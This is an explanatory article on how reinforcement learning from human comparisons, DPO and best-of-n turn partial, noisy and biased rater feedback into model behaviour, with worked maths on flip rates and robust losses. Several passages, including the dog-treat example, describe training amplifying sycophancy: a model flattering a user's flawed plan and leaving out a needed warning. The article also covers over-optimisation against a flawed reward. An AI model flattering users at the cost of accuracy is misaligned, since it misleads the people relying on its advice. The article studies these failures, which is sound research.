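# Learning from partial and noisy human preference feedback about model behaviour

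## How human comparisons train a model, and three ways they fall short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on human judgements of its outputs. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people will pick, and the first model is then trained to score well on those predictions. Researchers used the method on Atari games in 2017 and on language models from 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous at the end of 2022. Its main appeal is that it needs no written definition of a good answer. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

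By 2026, training on human comparisons is one of several methods developers use. They also train models on example answers and on tasks where a program can check the result. AI models now supply many of the judgements, at less than a cent each, while a human judgement costs a dollar or more. Leading labs still treat human judgements as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert. Human judgements contain mistakes and shared biases, and they cover only part of what people care about. How far they can still steer a model towards wanted behaviour depends on how developers use them in training.

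A user asks an assistant whether they should quit their job to sell home-made dog treats by monthly subscription. Their business plan leaves out postage, which would use up the whole profit on every box. The assistant drafts two answers. Answer A calls the idea charming and wishes the user luck, while answer B works out the postage and warns that each box would lose money. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or the user, clicks on the answer that seems better. The click records a comparison, and training starts from comparisons like this one.

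### From a click to a score

A click carries no information about how much better the chosen answer was, or why. To get from clicks to something a computer can maximise, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that raters favour the higher-scoring answer more often as the gap widens. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

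$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. Under this formula, even a rater whose taste matches the reward exactly will sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer by chance, mostly when the two scores are close.

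The reward model, which estimates these scores, is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. Suppose that during training the model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, and the rater chose A. Those scores imply a 43% probability of that choice, so the loss is 0.85. The next update raises A's score and lowers B's, with larger changes for less probable choices.

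One click affects the scores of many texts besides the two being compared. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, work through the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. Fitting the reward then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and the rejected answer. A and B differ in warmth, in length and in whether they mention postage. A click on A shifts weight towards whatever A had more of, and the new weights apply to later answers about mortgages, essays and chest pains.

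### From a score to a behaviour

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a request. The policy produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. No human needs to look at these answers. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in this later stage.

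The algorithm does not chase reward alone. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is the request, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model seldom gave. The weight β sets the price of moving away, so a smaller β means harder optimisation.

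This KL penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and it also preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best possible policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, training resembles a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

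The policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

That is the starting probability times e to the power of reward over β, divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training runs only approximate it.

The dog-treat plan shows how strongly the exponent can affect the model's behaviour. Suppose that A and B are the only answers available, that the starting model flatters one time in five, and that A scores one point above B, the gap a reward model would learn from raters who choose A 73% of the time. The optimal policy then flatters 40% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. A leaning among the raters can therefore become a near-certainty in the model without anyone making a further mistake.

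Because the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Training therefore searches only among behaviours the starting model could already produce. The starting probabilities come from earlier training, and developers choose β. Only r carries information about which answers to favour, and it comes entirely from human clicks. In programming, developers can use a test suite to correct a mistaken judgement, but nobody can run a test on the dog-treat plan. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from missing the chosen one. A better algorithm helps with the second problem but does not fix a target that rewards praise where a warning was due. If developers optimise hard enough against a flawed reward, the learned score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is called over-optimisation.

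### DPO and best-of-n

Developers can skip parts of this machinery. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the optimal-policy formula and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for A and B, so it cancels out of the gap between them, and the gap is all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

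$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

With DPO, a click on the flattering answer raises its probability relative to the critical one without an intermediate scoring stage. DPO is simpler to run, but it relies on the same clicks and the same assumption about how people choose, so any errors in the clicks directly affect the policy.

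Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n answers, scores them with the reward model and shows the user the top one. In the dog-treat case, the user sees a critical answer only if all n draws are critical, which happens with probability 0.8 to the power n. With four draws the user sees flattery 59% of the time, and with sixteen, 97%. Raising n therefore has much the same effect as lowering β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats both methods as reweightings of the starting model, with β-penalised training weighting each answer by the exponential of its reward and best-of-n weighting it by its rank in reward.

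Researchers often compare methods by how much each improves quality for a given KL distance from the starting model, and for best-of-n many of them computed that distance as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound, and it can be far from the true value. With two possible dog-treat answers, the true distance never exceeds log 5, about 1.61, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the win rate of best-of-n against the starting model, meaning the share of prompts on which its answer is better, is at most n/(n+1). This win rate is calculated with the same reward that picked the answer, so a high value doesn't show that the advice was sound.

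### Three defects in the human answers

A rater near the end of a long shift may mean to click B, the better answer, but click A by mistake. This is random error, unrelated to the content of the answers. The simplest way to describe it is with a flip rate ε, the probability that the recorded choice is the reverse of the intended one. The Bradley–Terry model also treats choices as partly random, but that randomness shrinks as the gap between the answers widens, whereas the flip rate is the same for obvious pairs and close ones. If ε is 0.1 and a hundred raters all intend to choose B, about ninety will click B and ten will click A. If they all intended to choose A, about ten would click B.

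Now suppose that every rater is alert and 73 in 100 choose A because praise is pleasant to read, even when it is for someone else. This is systematic error. It favours answers with a certain feature, and the next hundred raters will favour them too, so a larger dataset only reinforces the error. Shapira and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on such choices rewards agreement, because it is trained to reproduce what raters favour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shares the premise that training can absorb raters' bias into the reward model and then amplify it in the policy. When the bias is towards agreement, the result is sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the cost of accuracy. Lambert lists other biases, towards long answers, certain formatting, and answers with a good opening. The same book offers a rule of thumb that human comparisons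 are high in noise and low in bias, and AI judgements the reverse. Given the biases Lambert lists, "low" must mean low compared with an AI judge.

Feedback can be incomplete even when every rater chooses carefully and fairly. The raters compared two texts without seeing the user quit the job or finding out a year later whether the advice had worked. Several different rewards may then fit their choices equally well, such as one for advice that works and another for advice that sounds prudent to someone who reads it for two minutes. As long as the two rank every compared pair alike, no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. They differ only on answers that nobody compared, which the policy may well go on to produce. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer was good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often merely the better of those on offer. If both drafts had missed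 the postage, the rater would still have picked one, and training would have favoured it.

The defects can be hard to tell apart in a single click. A rater with no time to work out the postage might guess or go by tone, and in either case never learns how the business fared. But the defects need different remedies. A second rater will often catch a slip. To correct for a taste that raters share, developers need a different kind of rater or a deliberate adjustment. If the outcome is missing, they need information that nobody can get by rereading the two answers.

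### What a "noise rate" measures

Published figures seldom separate these defects. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) call a comparison noisy when it disagrees with a ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice, and describe 20–40% of the comparisons in use as noisy by that definition. They list crowd workers, AI judges and reward models under the same heading in one table. Such a noise rate measures disagreement with a reference, so it depends on the reference as much as on the raters.

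Suppose an expert and a group of raters judge a hundred pairs like A and B and disagree on thirty. Some of these disagreements may be slips, and others may come from the raters' weakness for praise. In a few, the rater may believe on reflection that a nervous beginner needs encouragement more than arithmetic, which is not obviously an error. Liu and colleagues list values alongside expertise, attention and consistency among the ways raters differ, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that such disagreement makes the notion of a ground truth problematic. Incomplete feedback raises the disagreement rate when the expert knows something the raters don't, such as the price of postage. But if the expert also judges from the text alone, neither side knows how the business will turn out, so they could agree on all hundred pairs and still be wrong about the plan.

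Even in a simulation, different mechanisms can produce the same error rate. Gao and colleagues build three kinds of artificial error. The first flips choices with a fixed probability, the second makes Bradley–Terry choices more erratic by shrinking the effective gap between rewards, and the third adds normally distributed noise to each answer's score before comparing them. They then tune all three to yield the same share of wrong labels. None of the three is biased towards praise or anything else, so experiments with them test how well training withstands scattered errors but not shared ones.

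### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof can show what the best possible learner would recover from a given kind of feedback in every case that meets the proof's assumptions, but real raters may not meet those assumptions. Researchers can also audit a dataset by re-examining comparisons that people have already made, which shows how often raters disagree and what they disagree about. Audits involve no training, so they don't show how the disagreement affects a model's behaviour.

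Experiments with simulated raters can measure that effect. A program chooses between the responses in each pair using a reference reward, a score the experimenters treat as the truth, and adds whatever kind and amount of error they want to study. The experimenters know the right answer to every pair and can increase one kind of error at a time, but the errors are realistic only if the program imitates human mistakes well. Human raters do get tired and respond to flattery, but paying them keeps the experiments small, and the final check is often another person's opinion of the text. Deployed systems come closest to the dog-treat case, since their users act on the advice and live with the result. They are also the hardest to learn from, because a company that changes its feedback often changes other things in the same release, and outsiders mostly see what it decides to publish.

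## Theory: the cost of random errors in human choices

The dog-treat seller now asks how to price a box. Answer A adds up the costs correctly and answer B leaves one out, and 90% of raters would choose A. Random error reverses some of these choices, at a flip rate of ε. If p is the share of raters who mean to choose A, then A's share of the clicks is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

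At a flip rate of 0.3, A's share falls from 90% to 66%, because A loses 27 of its 90 points and gains 3 of B's 10. This flip rate is the middle of the range Gao and colleagues give for the share of comparisons that are noisy, though not all noisy comparisons are random errors.

The same equation can be written as q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The flips shrink A's lead over an even split from 40 points to 16, but can't make it negative if ε is below one half. Random error therefore slows learning about a pair that raters compare directly, but doesn't reverse what the model learns.

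The flips do shrink the reward gap that the model learns. A reward model fitted to clean clicks would put A ahead by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points, but with the flips it puts A ahead by log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. No learned gap can exceed log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, however bad the worse answer is. A true gap of 5 points, such as one between sound and dangerous advice, is learned as 0.83, only slightly more than the 0.66 between the two price calculations.

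In the formula for the optimal policy, β divides the reward, so a smaller reward gap acts like a heavier KL penalty. At β = 1, a policy that starts by choosing A and B equally often would end up choosing A 90% of the time with clean clicks, and 66% with some clicks flipped at random. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) proves something similar for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. If the grader passes wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and fails right ones with probability ρ⁻, the learning signal shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The policy still improves on the starting model, but settles at a lower success rate than it would with clean rewards.

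More comparisons can make up for a smaller lead. The scatter in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of votes, so a lead 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many comparisons to detect. In general, a flip rate of ε multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1−2ε)² for pairs on which raters are almost evenly divided. The factor is larger for lopsided pairs, where votes hardly vary without flips, and is about 16 for the 90% pair.

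A bound proved by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, has the same dependence on ε. With n comparisons and d adjustable parameters, the error of their corrected policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

so 30% flips multiply the bound by 2.5, and 6.25 times as many comparisons bring it back down. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions followed the same scaling trend as clean data, though less tightly. The theory in that paper predicts the trend for noisy labels only at higher numbers of comparisons.

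### How much one answer can reveal

Information theory gives the cost in another form. A yes/no answer with flip rate ε carries at most

$$1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits, which is 1 bit when there are no errors and 0.12 bits at ε = 0.3.

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 levels of bluntness, and a user always prefers the answer closer to one ideal level. Comparing an answer at level 250 with one at level 751 shows whether the ideal is in the lower or upper half. Ten such questions are enough to find it if the user never makes an error, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats a search like this as sending its result through a noisy channel. Identifying one level in 1,000 takes 9.97 bits, so at 0.12 bits per choice, the search needs at least about 84 well-chosen questions.

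That figure is a lower bound for a search that nearly always succeeds. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) derives how many questions the best strategy needs for a given chance of failure. The leading terms of its formula come to about 110 questions for a 1% chance of ending at the wrong level. The paper also gives a rule for settling a single pair, which is to collect votes until one answer is far enough ahead. At a 30% flip rate, a lead of six votes gives 99% confidence and takes about 15 votes on average.

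| Flip rate ε | Comparisons needed on a close pair, relative to no flips | Bits per answer, at most | Questions to find one level in 1,000, at least | Average votes to settle one pair with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 36 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 0.12 | 84 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0.03 | 344 | 60 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 0.007 | 1,380 | 230 |

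Raising the error rate from zero to 20% harms learning fairly little, but raising it from 40% to 45% harms it more. A developer whose raters are close to guessing therefore gains more from making them slightly more careful than from adding many more raters.

These results assume that errors are independent from vote to vote. A rater who misread the cost table will probably misread it again, so the 15 votes have to come from different people. Gu and Xu cite earlier work on a stricter setting, where the same pair can't be compared twice and no method can put a long list in exactly the right order with near certainty. Each of the 84 questions must also split the remaining possibilities about evenly. An ordinary dataset compares whatever two answers the policy happened to produce, and many of those comparisons reveal less.

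### Losses that allow for flips

Collecting more clicks reduces the scatter but leaves the gap at 0.66. To recover the gap of 2.20, developers have to change the loss. L(A, B) denotes the usual loss, −log σ(r_A − r_B), on a record in which A beat B. The same corrections work for DPO.

The mildest change is label smoothing, which treats every click as probably right:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})$$

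Label smoothing applied to DPO is known as conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, and it guards against memorising. If raters saw a pair only once, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so a single misclick can push them apart without limit. The smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of log((1−ε)/ε), or 0.85 if 30% of labels are flipped, and rises if the gap widens further.

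Smoothing, however, mixes the recorded votes with their opposites a second time instead of undoing the flips. In the pricing example, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 56% for A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.26. The order is still right, but the gap is further from the truth than with no correction.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtract the swapped loss and rescale, a method they call robust DPO:

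$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, take a rater who means to choose A. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct and the numerator is (1−ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A). With probability ε the record is reversed and the numerator is (1−ε)L(B, A) − εL(A, B). The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

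$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{L}] = \frac{\left[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\right] L(A,B) + \left[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\right] L(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(A,B)$$

The L(B, A) terms cancel, and (1−ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator. On average, the corrected loss therefore equals the loss on the choice the rater meant to make. Minimising it over many clicks, some of them flipped, gives the same gap of 2.20 as clicks without errors would.

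The cancellation holds only on average, and any single click can be far off. At ε = 0.3 the loss is 1.75 times the ordinary loss minus 0.75 times the swapped one. Its variance around the clean value is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,(r_A - r_B)^2$$

The fraction is 0.14 at a 10% flip rate, 1.3 at 30%, 25 at 45% and more than 600 at 49%. Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and doesn't move the minimum. But it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, because the average signal then shrinks towards zero as ε nears one half.

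Most datasets contain each pair only once, so correct clicks on other pairs with similar features have to offset any flip. On a single comparison, the corrected loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets, so a large model that can fit every pair separately may still memorise the flips.

### Symmetric losses and lopsided slips

Some losses need no correction at all. A loss ℓ(z), where z is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), is an example with K = 1. With random flips its average becomes

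$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so both losses have the same minimisers and developers don't need to know ε. The logistic loss behind the Bradley–Terry fit lacks this property, because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows with the size of the gap.

*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to flips that are more common in one direction. Suppose raters tend to click the left-hand answer. Those who prefer it click the wrong one 10% of the time, and those who prefer the right-hand answer do so 40% of the time. Swapping the two answers along with the label doesn't change a comparison's meaning, so the two rates can be averaged to 25%, and the symmetric loss works as before.

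For any particular pair, the bias towards the left answer averages out only if each answer appears on the left equally often. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a critical answer to a flattering one, and raters click the left answer 90% of the time when they prefer it and 40% of the time when they don't. If the flattering answer always appeared on the left, it would get 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 62.5% of the clicks, reversing the majority. If each answer appeared on the left half the time, the flattering one would get 47.5% and lose, in line with the majority's preference. Developers need to randomise the order when they show the answers to raters, because shuffling the records afterwards can't correct the votes.

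Symmetric losses recover the order of the answers but not the size of the reward gaps between them. With the sigmoid loss, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is infinite whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer the better answer, so it doesn't distinguish a near tie from a strong preference. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward that ranks answers correctly is enough for training to improve on the starting model, which is a weaker guarantee than reaching the best policy. An earlier version of the paper, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), adds that the guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data and for errors that don't depend on the answers.

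### Doing without a known flip rate

Several methods from 2026 keep information about the size of the gap without asking for an exact ε. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use

$$-\log \frac{e^{z} + a}{e^{z} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

and treat a as a setting to tune. Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary likelihood of the recorded clicks with the flips written into it, −log[(1−ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]. Chowdhury and colleagues had considered that likelihood and called it biased, because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because its minimum is in the right place. Both are correct, and with the true ε and enough data it recovers the gap of 2.20 too. It also behaves better on single clicks. Its pull on the model fades when a click strongly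 contradicts what the model has already learned, while robust DPO pulls hardest on exactly those clicks. The disadvantage is that a correct click can have trouble changing the mind of a model that has started out wrong.

Wang and colleagues prove that developers can safely overestimate the flip rate, but their proof assumes that every rater would prefer the better answer if none made errors. In practice, raters can also genuinely disagree. If 73% prefer flattery, nobody makes an error, and developers assume a 30% flip rate, the loss treats the whole 27% minority as errors and pushes the gap between the two answers' scores towards infinity.

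Other methods give each comparison its own weight. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate for every comparison and for each direction. The ideal weights depend on the unknown true preferences and flip rates, so the method uses only the form of the ideal formula and learns the weights during training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also weights each comparison, and its simulations show that methods can lose accuracy by assuming a positive flip rate. Those simulations set aside a fifth of the comparisons, with their correct labels, for validation, which developers working from real clicks can't do. With clicks alone, the main sign of a slip is that it disagrees with the rest of the data, but so would the choice of the one rater who noticed the missing postage.

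### What Im and Li prove

The results so far concern the average loss or the best achievable fit. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, instead ask how often a model trained on flipped labels will rank a new pair wrongly. Their theorem covers DPO and several related losses, and it applies to models trained for a limited number of steps, as developers usually train them.

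The proof needs a simplified picture of the data. Requests come in two kinds, with opposite correct answers, and the answer is a single token. Inside the model, each kind of request forms a cluster of points on a high-dimensional sphere. The number d is the dimension of the sphere and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Each of the N training labels flips independently with probability ε. If the clusters also point in sufficiently different directions, and

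$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant c. The flip rate appears only in the condition. Below the threshold, flips don't weaken the guarantee at all, and more data moves the threshold closer to one half. Ignoring logarithms, N has to grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1−2ε)²), which is the cost factor from the voting example with an extra charge for loose clusters. At ε = ½ the labels are pure noise and the expected error is one half.

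The exponent depends heavily on the clusters. With d = 4,096, a typical size for Llama models, it is about −273 when γ is 1 and about −4 when γ is 0.1. Im and Li looked for these clusters in Llama-3.1-8B, using short statements that test for single personality traits, and found tight ones. The distance between clusters was 5.1 for statements about wanting to remove safety precautions and 18.3 for another trait, on which accuracy held up to higher flip rates. The distance also depends on the model. For the safety statements, it was 3.3 in a smaller Llama and 7.2 in a version trained to follow instructions.

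Open-ended advice is unlikely to fall into two neat clusters, so the theorem is better evidence about which kind of data makes training robust to flipped labels than about how many such labels a chatbot's training can tolerate. The theorem also concerns the ranking of supplied pairs, whereas a policy writes its own answers. Im and Li leave reinforcement learning on fresh feedback to future work.

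### When the assumptions fail

Robust DPO requires a value for ε, which developers can't estimate from the votes on a single pair. A 66% share for answer A fits a 90% preference with 30% flips, a 70% preference with 10% flips, or a 66% preference with none. The true gap in these cases is 2.20, 0.85 and 0.66 respectively. Overestimating ε can do more harm than underestimating it. If the true rate is 0.3 and developers assume 0.2, the corrected gap is 1.19, which is closer to the true 2.20 than the uncorrected 0.66. If they assume 0.34 or more, the loss has no finite minimum and the gap grows without limit.

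Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out comparisons, though those comparisons also contain flips. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate flip rates from data for mathematics and programming tasks, where answers can be checked against a correct one. For advice, developers could include pairs with an obvious winner and count the raters' mistakes, but raters may make mistakes less often on these pairs than on hard ones.

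The 2025 version of the symmetric-loss paper points out that people are more likely to mislabel two similar answers than two very different ones, which would break the assumption that errors are independent of content. If the flip rate depends only on how close the pair is and stays below one half, the order within each pair does not change. But a single value of ε then corrects obvious pairs too much and close ones too little.

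Slips that favour a particular kind of answer do more damage. If the 40% slip rate applies to anyone who means to choose the critical answer, wherever it appears on the screen, the flattering answer gets 62.5% of the clicks even though 55% of raters prefer criticism. Randomising the order of the answers or collecting more data won't help. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a case where flips depended on length, and a loss designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above.

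The last assumption is that the model can represent the true preferences. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound applies to policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, and it requires the starting model's answers to vary enough along all of those features. If no feature distinguishes a plan that covers postage from one that doesn't, correcting for the flips only brings the model closer to what it would have learned from error-free clicks with the same features.

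A plain Bradley–Terry fit fails this test whenever there are flips, because when all pairs are compared, no set of rewards reproduces the shrunken gaps exactly. The shrinkage can also change the order of answers that raters never compared directly. Suppose four answers W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and raters compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. With 30% flips, the fit puts W 0.83 points above Z. It puts X 0.63 above Y and Y 0.63 above Z, which places X 1.26 above Z and therefore above W. More comparisons of the same three pairs would not correct this order. A loss that includes the correct flip rate would recover the true gaps and rank W first.

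## Theory: what incomplete feedback leaves undecided

Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, developers might not know what the policy should do. They would know which of any two answers raters prefer, but several rewards can fit all of those comparisons, and the best policy under one reward may be bad under another.

### When comparisons settle the reward

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, developers can work out reward gaps from vote shares. With enough votes on enough pairs, they can place every answer to a request on one scale. The zero point of that scale stays unknown, but only the gaps matter.

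Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this also works for behaviour that takes many steps, such as a robot's route. Raters compare trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, and tend to favour the one with the higher return, or total reward. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the choices determine the return of every possible trajectory up to a constant, and therefore the best policy, even if they don't determine which step earned the reward.

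The proof assumes that raters see the whole trajectory and that every pair comes up many times. It also does not determine the reward in situations that could not arise during training. If such situations arise later, the policy's behaviour depends on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

### Why error-free choices reveal less

Developers can recover the size of the reward gap between two answers only because Bradley–Terry raters sometimes choose the worse answer, and do so more often when the gap is small. A rater who never errs makes the same choice whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. Error-free choices therefore show the order of the answers but not the strength of the preference, so they are more ambiguous than noisy choices.

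For a single request, the order of the answers is enough to find the best one. Strength of preference matters when a policy has to weigh one result against another, for instance because the outcome depends on chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss of 10. On average, the risky action is better by half a point if the win is worth 11 and worse by half a point if it is worth 9. In both cases, raters rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. Similarly, if the dog-treat seller asks whether to order a year's worth of printed boxes, no number of error-free comparisons of the three possible outcomes can show which advice is right.

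In principle, Bradley–Terry raters' choices would show whether the win is worth 9 or 11, because they would pick the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if it is worth 9 and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. In practice, a misclick rate of one in a thousand would hide the difference. Developers could ask about outcomes in between, whose smaller gaps add up to the large one, but they would still have to know how often raters err at each gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and it does not hold if the flip rate is unknown.

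People's decisions reveal more about their preferences when they have to decide under uncertainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) compares two decisions about quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfect test came back negative, so that decision reveals nothing about a person's values. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the person weighs freedom against public health. The best rule is to quarantine when the probability of disease passes a threshold, which depends on how bad it is to quarantine a healthy traveller compared with releasing an infected one. Estimating that threshold to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 observed decisions if the probabilities of disease range evenly from 0 to 1.

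In the seller's case, ordering the boxes breaks even at a 48% chance of success if the win is worth 11, and at 53% if it is worth 9. A single error-free choice at even odds would distinguish these two values, provided the rater knows the odds.

Knox and colleagues suggest another solution: assuming that raters judge the decision rather than its outcome. Such a rater prefers the better gamble even when it loses, so error-free choices then identify the best policy. The assumption requires raters to recognise the best decision, which is harder in a field they don't know.

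The same paper describes an ambiguity that noise in the raters' choices doesn't resolve. When raters compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of their choices. But an agent that loses a point per step should finish its task quickly, while one that gains a point per step should never finish.

### Requests as voters

A policy also has to weigh results because it can't learn a separate response to every possible request. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a language model as a set of strategies from earlier training plus a rule that assigns requests to strategies. Training on comparisons changes only the rule. The model can't tell all requests apart, so it sometimes uses the same strategy for requests that call for different ones. Choosing that strategy resembles an election in which the requests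 are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

The following numbers fit an example in the paper. The model has to use one strategy for all three requests.

| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total value | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C is the best choice overall, although it never comes first. Standard RLHF ranks strategies by how many other strategies they beat across all requests, a voting rule known as the Borda count, so it picks A. No other method could reliably do better from the same data, because every ranking would stay the same if C were worth 0.1 on each request instead of 0.9, and A would then be best.

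Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any starting model and training method, there is some true measure of value under which the trained policy falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if comparisons are unlimited and error-free and raters judge fresh outputs throughout training. The main condition is that there are far more possible requests than strategies or internal states that the model can distinguish.

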